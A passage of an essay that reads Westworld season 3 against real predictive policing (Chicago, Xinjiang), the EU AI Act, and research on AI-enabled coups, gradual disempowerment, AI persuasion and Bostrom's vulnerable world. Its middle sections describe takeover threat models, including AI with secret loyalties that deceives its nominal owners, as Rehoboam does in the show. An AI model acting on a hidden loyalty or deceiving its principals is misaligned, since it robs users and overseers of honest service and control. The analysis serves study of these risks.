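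Saunders and colleagues, at the research institute RAND, evaluated this pilot. They could not assign people to the list at random, so they compared those on it with people who had similar scores but had been left off, partly because the reviewers had made their own choices. They weighted the unlisted group to resemble the listed group in age, arrest history and other known features. This comparison can mislead if the reviewers knew something that the data did not record, but it is much stronger than a comparison with the general public.

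Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, but it made an arrest for a shooting more likely, by an estimated factor of 2.88. That estimate is based on only nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The police told the researchers that after a shooting they had looked at people on the list as possible suspects. They were using a list of likely victims to find suspects, much as Rehoboam uses the danger predicted in Caleb's file as a reason to keep him down.

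Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that this may have helped the police solve some shootings, but they found no evidence that it prevented any. Homicides fell after the list appeared, but the fall had begun months earlier. Commanders had received almost no guidance about what to do for the people on the list, and most just told officers to contact them. Fortune (2016) reported that John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, blamed the failure more on how Chicago carried out the programme than on the idea.

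The numbers also illustrate the base-rate problem. Three of the 426 people on the list died by homicide in the following year. That rate, 0.7%, was 233 times the rate for residents without a criminal record, yet the other 423 were not killed. The list also did not include 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims.

Later versions used different information, such as a person's age at their latest arrest and whether they had been shot before, and predicted whether they would be involved in a shooting as shooter or victim. The police said in 2016 that three out of four shooting victims that year had been on the list. Chicago magazine pointed out that nobody outside the department could check this. The result would be remarkable if the police meant the thousand or so names that the magazine described, but not if they meant everyone with a score. The department scored everyone arrested in the previous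 four years, and by July 2018 that came to 399,412 people. In the year that Saunders and colleagues studied, 79% of homicide victims had a criminal history, which officers could have known without a model.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found many other faults. The department had not updated the scores for nearly two and a half years. Someone arrested for a minor offence could have a score, while a gunshot victim who had never been arrested could not. The model counted arrests even when a court had acquitted the person or prosecutors had dropped the case. Officers wrote the scores into arrest reports, and the department passed them to the sheriff and sometimes to prosecutors. One district commander believed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police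 had confirmed only 16.3% as gang members.

The department shut the models down on 1 November 2019, after spending $3.8 million in federal grants to develop them. It continued its programme of warning visits, with people referred by other means.

### The argument for acting on a risk

The best argument for such lists is that violence is concentrated. Saunders and colleagues cited research showing that a small minority of offenders commits most crimes, so a police force with limited staff should not divide its attention equally among everyone. Someone has to decide whom to warn or help first, and an officer's hunch may be worse than a formula. Someone can die if the police miss a person who is about to be shot, while a mistaken offer of counselling wastes a little money and perhaps causes some embarrassment.

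Chicago's figures give this argument some support. The police had to contact about 142 people on the list to reach one who would die within the year. A city might well pay for 142 offers of work or drug treatment if they had a fair chance of saving that person, and many of the other 141 would probably benefit too. But the same ratio is intolerable if the police respond with raids. Saunders and colleagues write that false alarms matter less when the response is benign and cheap, but can become "a huge problem" when it is invasive.

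The argument lacks good evidence that the help works when a computer chooses the people. Programmes that combine warnings with offers of support have shown promise in reducing violence, but police and community workers picked the participants, and most studies measured crime in the area without following them. In the Chicago pilot, only one of 22 districts both sent letters and brought along a charity that could arrange services, and the researchers could not tell whether anyone had used those services.

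The British government has made a more cautious case for research on predicting murder. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about the Ministry of Justice's Homicide Prediction Project, which the ministry had renamed Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment. The project used police and probation records to look for characteristics that raise the risk of someone committing homicide. Statewatch said the data covered between 100,000 and 500,000 people and included information about victims and about mental health, addiction and self-harm. The ministry replied that it had used data only on people with at least one criminal conviction. It described the project as research into the risks posed by people on probation and promised to publish a report.

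A statistician can test whether old records could have identified murderers without sending an officer to anyone's door, and may find that they could not. Probation services in England and Wales also already have to judge risk, and use a scoring system to do it. But murder is exceptionally hard to predict. England and Wales have recently had fewer than 600 homicides a year among some 60 million people, or around 10 per million, a tenth of the base rate in the example above. The rate is higher among convicted offenders, but still low enough to produce many false alarms. The disclosed documents do not show that the ministry had used the new model to decide what happened to anyone, and Pasco's experience is a reason to settle whether it should before it does.

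### Flags and camps in Xinjiang

The closest real counterpart to Serac's facility is in Xinjiang, in western China, where the authorities have sent Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to "political education" camps. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers data on residents and alerts officials to those it marks as suspicious. Human Rights Watch (2018) spoke to two people who had seen the system generate lists of people for the police to round up. Later Human Rights Watch reports cited estimates of up to a million people in the camps.

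Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the app that officials used to access the platform. It found that the app prompted officials to collect data on 36 types of people, including those who had stopped using a smartphone and those who did not socialise with their neighbours. The system also tracked phones, vehicles and identity cards. It alerted officials if it lost track of someone's phone, or if someone other than a car's registered owner bought petrol for it.

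These rules come close to treating unpredictability as a crime. When a phone disappears from the network, the police learn nothing about its owner's plans, but they have a gap in their information. A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed, includes "switching off their phone repeatedly" among the reasons for detention. The authorities sent one man to a camp because they could not eliminate their suspicion of him. Another entry concerns a woman who had received four calls from abroad; when Human Rights Watch rang the number, it reached her sister.

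About 10% of the people on the Aksu list were there for "terrorism" or "extremism", and the authorities did not accuse any of them of committing or planning violence. Many of the other reasons were ordinary religious acts, such as studying the Quran without permission. The IJOP applies to a population that the government already distrusts because of its religion and ethnicity, whereas outliers in *Westworld* seem to come from anywhere. Much of the IJOP also resembles a checklist more than a forecast. Maya Wang, who led the research, called such platforms "a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repression.

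Officials were supposed to check each flag before they detained anyone. The *China Cables*, leaked government documents that an international group of journalists published in 2019, show that this gave little protection. According to a June 2017 bulletin in the cables, reported by The Irish Times, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in six days. After verification, 15,683 of them were sent to "education and training" and police criminally detained another 706, together about two-thirds of those flagged. Even if the IJOP had been a good test for rare violence, careful officials would have cleared nearly all of these people.

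An official who worked with the system told Human Rights Watch that local quotas had led to arrests of people who were merely drunk or lazy. Later, he and his colleagues, tired of the endless checks, asked leading questions so they could mark people as safe. Human review had failed, first by confirming baseless suspicions and then by becoming a formality.

China disputes nearly all of this. It says its technology targets criminals precisely and that the camps were vocational training centres. Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019) reported that China's embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". But an expert on classified Chinese documents examined them for ICIJ, which published them, and judged them authentic. Members of the Uyghur diaspora also recognised 18 relatives on the Aksu list. A police database obtained by The Intercept (2021) suggests some people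 in re-education had fixed terms, which contradicts the official position that release depended on their progress.

Re-education and reconditioning are both meant to return people to society once they are acceptable to those in charge. The Aksu list records stricter treatment for detainees who talked back. The Chinese government said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity, and said in 2024 that many of the laws and policies behind them were still in place. The main leaks contain files from 2019 or earlier, so it is hard to establish how the police use the IJOP in 2026.

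### What the European Union has banned

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling, putting into service or using an AI system that assesses or predicts a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's preamble lists nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics.

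The word "solely" narrows the ban. The article expressly allows AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police may use software to analyse evidence against a suspect, for example. The ban also generally excludes forecasts about places, because they do not assess a particular person, and systems that look for fraud by companies. The Act as a whole does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It permits some other police risk assessments but classes them as high-risk, with stricter duties due to apply later.

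None of the programmes above took place in the EU, but they show where the boundary lies. Pasco marked students for their grades and absences, which looks like what the article is meant to prevent, but the Act might not cover the county's tool. A lawyer for the plaintiffs called it "a glorified Excel spreadsheet", and the Act does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules that people have written. The article would probably not have covered Chicago's first list either, because the list predicted who would be killed. Defenders of the British project could argue that criminal convictions are objective facts, but it is doubtful that an old conviction is "directly linked" to a murder that has not happened.

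This article would be harder to apply to Rehoboam than one might expect. Rehoboam's forecast of Caleb's suicide does not concern a crime, and it lists outliers because it cannot predict their behaviour, without predicting that any of them will break the law. Serac would have to answer for the facility in Sonora under the much older rule against imprisoning people without charge or trial.

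## Serac's hidden rule and the concentration of power through AI

Almost nobody knows that Serac exists, so no court could try him for what he did in Sonora. He holds no office and has no public record. Jaworski called him an enigma "in a world where everything is trackable and filmed". Martin Connells tries to kill Dolores merely for asking about him. Serac often appears as a hologram, so when the false Connells sets off a bomb at Incite, it kills Serac's assistant but leaves him unharmed. According to Bustle, many viewers suspected that the real Serac had died and that Rehoboam was impersonating him.

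Serac's position is an extreme case of concentration of power, in which one person or a small group gains decisive control over a society and others cannot check it. It is also unusual because he leaves governments and companies in place and works through the people who run them.

### Ruling through other people

Liam is only Incite's figurehead, and Mic's *'Westworld' season 3 finally lets us in on what it all means* described his stature as "all performative". His ignorance protects Serac better than a well-informed deputy's discretion would, because Liam can truthfully tell a journalist that he does not know what the machine is doing, and a rival who bribes him will learn very little. Serac had treated Liam's father much the same way, and in Jaworski's account Dempsey Sr.'s greed eventually left him locked out of the machine.

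Serac treats politicians more roughly. "Genre" opens with him giving orders to Brazil's president, and Jaworski writes that Serac uses what he learns from Rehoboam to bully world leaders. The president stays in office, and Brazilians have no reason to think anyone else is governing them. If they vote him out, Serac can threaten his successor. This part of Serac's rule depends least on long-range forecasts, since he can threaten a president with a damaging fact about his past.

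In the sixth episode, "Decoherence" (19 April 2020), Serac takes over Delos by force. He has a board member killed to stop the company from blocking him, then orders the destruction of the park's hosts and tests the staff for hosts among them. Evangelista thought he was "acting like a dictator", and The Spool noted that Incite's logo replaced Delos's on the building's monitors. By this point people have read their profiles and order is collapsing, so he has less to lose by ruling openly.

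### Who gives the orders

In the finale, Maeve hears whispering and discovers that Serac wears an earpiece through which Rehoboam tells him what to say. He readily admits it and tells her that he has lived in chaos. Now, he says, "I choose to obey," as quoted in TVLine's *Westworld Season 3 Finale Recap* (2020).

Recaps differ on how fully Serac obeyed Rehoboam. Doux Reviews (2020) concluded that he had followed direct instructions all along and that the machine chose most of his dialogue. The Daily Dot wrote that he had given up control of his own life to act as Rehoboam's human counterpart, while Looper's *The Ending Of Westworld Season 3 Explained* said the machine operated him. Bustle went furthest, saying that he obeyed its every command and had as little free will as the hosts once did.

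The comparison between Serac and the hosts goes too far. A host in its loop did not know it was following a script, whereas Serac knows he is following one and says he chose to. He also expects the machine to obey him. Near the end he tells it to call the police and gets no response, because it now takes orders from Caleb. Until then, Rehoboam had dictated Serac's decisions while still accepting his commands.

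Serac's authority over Rehoboam meant little in practice. He was free to ignore what it told him through his earpiece, but he had no independent way to check it, and he had persuaded himself never to defy it because he believed that departing from the plan would lead to extinction.

Rehoboam seems to pursue the aim that the brothers gave it decades earlier, rather than power for its own sake. It complies when Caleb tells it to erase itself, which a machine that wanted to keep power would presumably refuse to do. If so, the Serac of 2058 is following a plan that he helped to write when he was much younger, soon after he had seen Paris destroyed. He knew nothing of Dolores then, and by 2058 he has stopped making his own decisions.

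### Three ways to seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, analysed how a small group could use AI to take over a country. It started from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can leak a plan or quietly fail to carry it out. If AI systems can do these people's work, a ruler no longer needs their cooperation. The report identified three dangers: AI workforces that are loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities powerful enough to decide the outcome.

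Rehoboam gives Serac only part of a loyal workforce. It does planning that would otherwise take a large staff, any of whom might object to the facility in Sonora, but his guards and technicians are human and not very good. The Ringer remarked that a company with so much information ought to be able to hire better security. Serac tries to add hosts to his forces by giving Maeve a new body and promising her allies, and he carries a device that can freeze her. In the finale she makes the device overheat in his hand and kills his guards. Maeve serves Serac because he has leverage over her, which is much weaker than the loyalty that worried Davidson and colleagues. They were concerned about systems trained by their developers to obey one person, which would have no separate goal like Maeve's search for her daughter.

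An AI has a secret loyalty when it appears to serve its users or a legitimate institution but actually serves someone else. Rehoboam fits this description closely. Employers believe that it finds them good workers, and Liam believes that he owns it. The death of Liam's father, Dempsey, shows why such a loyalty is hard to detect. According to Kotaku Australia, Dempsey felt safe with Serac because he had asked Rehoboam whether Serac would harm him, and it had answered no. Serac then killed him in one of the white spaces that Serac says the machine cannot foresee. Serac may be telling the truth about this, but a machine that was secretly protecting him would have given Dempsey the same answer, and Dempsey could not have known whether that answer was a mistake or a lie.

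Serac later falls victim to the same trick. The last memory his technician removes from Dolores contains a program from Solomon that transfers control of Rehoboam to Caleb. For a short time, Serac gives orders to a machine that is secretly loyal to someone else.

He also has exclusive access. Privacy laws meant to protect the public came only after Dempsey had collected his data. They would have stopped any competitor from doing the same, so they may have protected Serac's monopoly. Davidson and colleagues expected an exclusive lead to come from AI speeding up AI research. A developer a few months ahead would soon have systems much better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. Serac's lead comes mainly from data and lasts for nearly twenty years, which is less believable because governments have their own records and strong reasons to build a rival machine.

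Serac's rule therefore lacks one element of a coup, the visible seizure of office. A general who announces on television that he has taken over gives every soldier and judge in the country a reason to decide whether to obey him. Serac's orders come through the usual president, so nobody knows there is a decision to make. But like anyone who replaces officials with AI, Serac is vulnerable because he has removed people who might have stopped the machine if it went wrong, and by 2058 even he had given up judging its orders.

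Davidson and colleagues wrote about future systems, and no coup of this kind has happened. Among other remedies, they proposed that developers test AI for secret loyalties, train it to refuse to help with coups, and avoid giving a few people sole access to the most capable systems. Of these, wider access would have weakened Serac most, because a Brazilian government with a comparable machine could have worked out what he knew and what he was likely to do next.

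### Losing control without a plotter

People could also lose control without anyone like Serac. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that economies and states serve human interests partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them alive and reasonably content, even if it cares little about them. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

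AI could remove this dependence. Companies that let AI make decisions would outcompete more cautious ones, wages would fall, and people would have less money to influence what companies produce. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to give its citizens a say. Companies could use their growing wealth to push laws and public opinion towards further automation. Kulveit and colleagues described a milder outcome, in which people may be comfortable or even richer but decide less and less, and an extreme one, in which they can no longer afford food or land because AI systems use resources more profitably. They said that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

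Their account could fill the gap in Incite's history, the decade or so in which a tool for picking shares became one for managing lives. If the first employers to use Rehoboam's scores hired slightly better workers, their competitors would have had to use the scores too, and banks and ministries might have followed. A machine would have ended up in charge of society without anyone choosing that, and by the time a government questioned the arrangement, refusing to take part would have put it at a disadvantage. This is easier to believe than Serac threatening every president in turn, and it better answers The Ringer's question about where the world's governments were.

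*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes people losing influence as automation replaces their work. In the season, people in Los Angeles still have jobs, including Caleb, who works in construction. Society depends on workers like him, and they could in principle bring it to a halt by striking, yet they have no more influence than if robots had replaced them. To strike, they would need to know that they share a grievance, but each of Rehoboam's subjects sees only their own rejections and puts them down to bad luck. Serac's secrecy therefore denies them the influence their work would otherwise give them.

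Serac himself gives up control because he is afraid of what people would do without a plan, even though he has no competitor. Kulveit and colleagues focused on economic pressure, but fear could also lead a government to hand its decisions to a machine, especially after a disaster like the one in Paris.

Their argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, and nobody has yet measured such a loss of control across a whole society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observed that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI still needed people for much important work, companies and states would still need them too.

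### Out-persuading the experts

Rehoboam changes what people are able to do without trying to change their opinions. A real ruler might find it easier to change people's minds, and AI has become very good at that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

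In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Others had a neutral chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics, which showed how much the ratings would have changed anyway. The human persuaders included world champions in competitive debating. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions by roughly 13 points more than the neutral chat did, and every group of humans did worse:

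| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

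For the coaching, Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at a human speed and length. Normally it answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the experiment's groups, the average number of claims predicted the average change of opinion with an R² of 0.89. This is far higher than the scores for forecasting lives, but it is based on the averages of only 13 groups, not on individual people.

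In these experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people whose partners made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to. A ruler could exploit this without knowing anything about the listener. Dolores won Caleb over with details of his childhood, whereas the AI got its advantage from saying more in the same time.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence.

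These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants in the opinion experiments again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable lasting effect on donations. Anyone who wanted to govern by persuasion would have to keep talking to people, much as Rehoboam has to keep correcting people's lives.

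Talking to people regularly is much easier for whoever runs a popular chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and that suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. Two rival parties with equal access to the same AI would both depend on its owner. The researchers also saw a possible benefit, since cheap persuasion could help a small charity or a local campaign compete with richer opponents. Which effect would be larger depends on the number of suppliers, and Incite has no rival in the season.

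### Surveillance and the people who build AI

"The Adolescence of Technology," a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes how a government could use AI against its own citizens. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found his remedies more interesting than his warnings. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the four tools of oppression he worried about: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI that advises on strategy. Serac has the surveillance and the adviser. He apparently has no weapon swarms, and he has little use for propaganda while the public doesn't know he is controlling them.

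Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for defence, but with absolute bans on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. The Decoder reports that he found autonomous weapons a harder case and worried mainly about there being too few "fingers on the button". In his later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that trained human soldiers are more likely to object to an illegal order than a fully automated drone army. He therefore proposed that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation. Serac's machine, by contrast, is one that courts have no way to address.

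The later essay also warns that AI could infer "the innermost details of every citizen's life" from information that is already widely available. Amodei thought existing civil liberties law had not anticipated this. It would be dangerous even if AI forecast lives badly, because a government that wants to find its opponents needs to know what people think now. That is much easier to infer from their messages than whether they will marry in ten years.

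In September 2025, Semafor reported that Anthropic had annoyed the White House by refusing to let contractors for federal law enforcement use its models for domestic surveillance. In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

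The dispute centered on the word "lawful". If Amodei is right that the law has not caught up with inference by AI, a government could legally build files like Rehoboam's. But the department also has a serious argument, since voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, while nobody elected Amodei. A company head who decides what a state may do with its most important technology also has a great deal of unchecked power, even if he uses it to prevent surveillance. The Decoder mentions critics who saw his warnings as a way to limit competition, and others who pointed to Anthropic's own $200 million contract with the Pentagon. A law on what governments may infer about their citizens would be better than leaving the decision to whoever wins such disputes.

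Existing checks on developers mostly require disclosure. Amodei lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported, which he says aim to make developers publish their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. He now wants compulsory testing by outside experts, and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. He limits the government's power to these four risks, partly to prevent political favouritism. An AI that was secretly loyal to one man might therefore pass if it was safe in all four respects.

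On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could have exposed Serac by asking who can change the system, because the answer would have included a man who does not officially exist. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Incite could have declined to sign, or signed and let Liam answer the auditor's questions.

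### The sceptics' reply

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, rejected the idea that AI is about to escape ordinary human control. They compared it to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because people had to redesign their work around them. Once a capable system exists, someone still has to turn it into useful products, and organisations have to learn to rely on them, which happens slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished intelligence from power. A very capable system can do little if the people around it restrict its access and check its work.

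Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies well to Rehoboam's control of jobs. Caleb is trapped only if nearly every decent employer follows the machine's advice. If a fifth of them preferred to interview applicants themselves, he could keep applying until he reached one. Incite would first have had to persuade nearly all decent employers, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it to meet the most resistance at that stage.

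Slow adoption is less reassuring about the coups that Davidson and colleagues described, because a small group with far better hacking or planning tools than anyone else could use them without waiting for others to adopt them. The disagreement is then about whether any group could gain such a large lead and whether well-defended governments and companies could withstand it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because they thought humans were already close to the limit of what is possible. AI's victory in a Metaculus forecasting contest is evidence against the forecasting prediction. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are less direct evidence about the persuasion prediction, since changing one's mind about a policy is not against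 one's interests, and giving away part of a £1 bonus barely is. But the experiments do show that expert debaters were well short of the limit in ordinary persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless gave the sceptics some support. Their participants had agreed to take part in paid research, and conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes, far longer than most people would give a stranger's political message. The researchers noted that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is when the aim is to influence a whole population.

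Narayanan and Kapoor opposed restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, because this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies. They preferred to make institutions more resilient to misuse. Wider access also makes misuse easier, which is why Amodei wants a government to be able to block some models. In Serac's Los Angeles, though, the harm comes from the lack of alternatives, because an employer who doubts Rehoboam's assessment of Caleb has no other system to consult.

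## Serac's case for a planner that prevents catastrophe

Serac would defend this lack of alternatives because he believes people left to make their own decisions will eventually destroy humanity, so somebody has to plan for everyone. The danger he describes is not absurd, even though his murders and the facility in Sonora make his argument sound like an excuse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined a similar danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and argued that protecting civilisation from it might take worldwide surveillance.

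### What Serac learned from Paris

Serac and his brother, Jean-Mi, were children when a nuclear explosion destroyed Paris in 2025 and killed their family. *Westworld y el canon conservador* (Barría-Rodríguez, 2021) transcribes the speech in the episode "Genre" in which Serac recalls the explosion. It instantly killed everyone who had known him except Jean-Mi, who kept them both alive until rescuers came. Serac said that God had abandoned them. Jean-Mi replied that God had never existed, and the brothers set out to build a god.

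Society collapsed in every projection they ran, and Serac blamed the outliers. Solomon later tells Caleb that its projections stopped ending in collapse only when Serac began removing outliers, and that crime and hunger then fell worldwide.

Serac's argument rests on four claims: some people can cause a catastrophe by themselves, or soon will be able to; one of them eventually will if nobody intervenes; nobody can tell in advance which one; and humanity can't recover from extinction or learn from it. If all four are true, a society that acts against people only after they commit a crime will eventually act too late to prevent catastrophe. The argument doesn't require most people, or even most outliers, to be violent.

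### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thought humanity had avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagined that it had required only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. A government could have closed physics departments, but it could not have collected every piece of glass. Extortionists, nihilists and people curious to see the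 result would then have destroyed many cities.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have very different motives. A few people, whom Bostrom called the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

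Serac tries to change all three. He detains people before they act, gives orders to presidents, and uses reconditioning to change what people want. Bostrom had little hope for changing motives, because with some technologies a single person who still wanted to cause a catastrophe could do so.

For the first problem, he described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. An AI interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He also considered locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thought that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might well accept detaining a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

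Bostrom's argument resembles Serac's programme but has a much narrower purpose. It supports stopping acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as preparing a weapon of mass destruction, but gives no reason to keep Caleb out of a decent job or advise him against marriage. Even if there were many black-ball technologies, they would justify only a small part of what Rehoboam does.

Paris is also poor evidence for detaining outliers. Serac doesn't say who caused the explosion, but a government is more likely than a private group. Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons and knew of no private group that had ever possessed one. Watching ordinary citizens would not have prevented the explosion. Bostrom even thought that better domestic surveillance might make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars had depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting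 their people. Protecting Paris would have required some power over governments, which Serac also has. In "Genre" he threatens to devalue Brazil's currency and remove its president unless the president stops a violent regional movement. Serac's childhood experience supports this kind of control much better than it supports the facility in Sonora.

Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis was true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. He offered one reason for surveillance and global governance, to be weighed against reasons he mostly left aside, such as the dangers that despots would no longer need to fear rebellion and that people with unpopular beliefs would have nowhere to hide. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejected even this limited case for surveillance. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist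 Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

### A thousand dangerous people

Some arithmetic shows why Serac finds it hard to stop. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 0.01% chance per year of ending civilisation, independently of one another. The chance that none of them does so in 50 years is

$$0.9999^{1000 \times 50} \approx 0.0067$$

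or about 0.7%. If a planner removes 90% of them, the exponent falls to 5,000 and the chance of survival rises to about 61%.

A planner can also cause a catastrophe. The machine might fail, its owner might go mad, or someone worse might seize it. If c is the share of dangerous people the planner removes and q is the yearly chance that it brings about a disaster of its own, the chance of surviving 50 years is

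$$S = 0.9999^{1000(1-c)\times 50} \times (1-q)^{50}$$

| Dangerous people removed | Survival if the planner adds no risk | Survival if the planner adds 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (no planner) | 0.7% | – |
| 50% | 8% | 5% |
| 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99% | 95% | 58% |
| All | 100% | 61% |

Each removal multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.005, so the gain grows from about 0.003 percentage points for the first removal to about half a point for the last. A planner who has found 900 of the 1,000 has more to gain from the next one than he had from the first, so he has no natural stopping point.

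Serac also has to search everywhere, and among ten billion people, even a test that was right 99% of the time would flag about 100 million harmless people. Even if he had a perfect list of the thousand, each of them has only about a 0.5% chance of acting over 50 years, so about 199 of every 200 people he detained would never have done anything.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He estimated that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to cause a catastrophe. It might take anywhere from one to thousands. If the possible numbers span three powers of ten, each equally likely, halving the residual makes a difference in about a tenth of cases, and if they span six, in about a twentieth.

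The last column of the table is less favorable to Serac. A planner who removed every dangerous person but had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would leave humanity no safer than a harmless planner who missed a hundred of them. Even so, a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe is far better than the 0.7% chance without a planner. On these figures, removing 90% of the dangerous people would be worthwhile unless the planner's own chance of causing a catastrophe exceeded about 8.6% a year.

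But the figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If each dangerous person's yearly chance were 0.001% instead of 0.01%, humanity would have a 61% chance of surviving with no planner. A planner who removed 90% of the danger but added a 1% risk each year would lower that to 58%. Serac would need to know the danger to within a factor of ten to be sure he was not making things worse. Nothing in the season suggests that he does, and he leaves his own risk out of the calculation. Rehoboam lasts nineteen years before an intruder takes control of it. One case can't establish a rate, but it gives little reason to think 1% is too high.

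### Safeguards, resentment and defences

Bostrom acknowledged that a future government could turn a surveillance system against its people, a risk he called "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggested designing the system to work only with the permission of several independent parties, each seeing only what it needed. He also argued that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would build in a crisis. Serac, by contrast, built his system after a disaster and shares control of it with nobody.

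The number of dangerous people may also depend on how the planner treats everyone else. Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, objected that Bostrom had treated the apocalyptic residual almost as a fixed group. Ye Wenjie is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth, years after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Ćirković proposed that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation, so expanding surveillance could create more of them, which would seem to justify still more surveillance.

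A novel is weak evidence for this, and Ćirković didn't estimate the size of the effect. But even a small effect could matter. If Serac's methods drove one person in ten million to want revenge on the world, there would be a thousand such people in a population of ten billion. Caleb is a small-scale example, since Serac's staff reconditioned him and he gives the order to delete Rehoboam.

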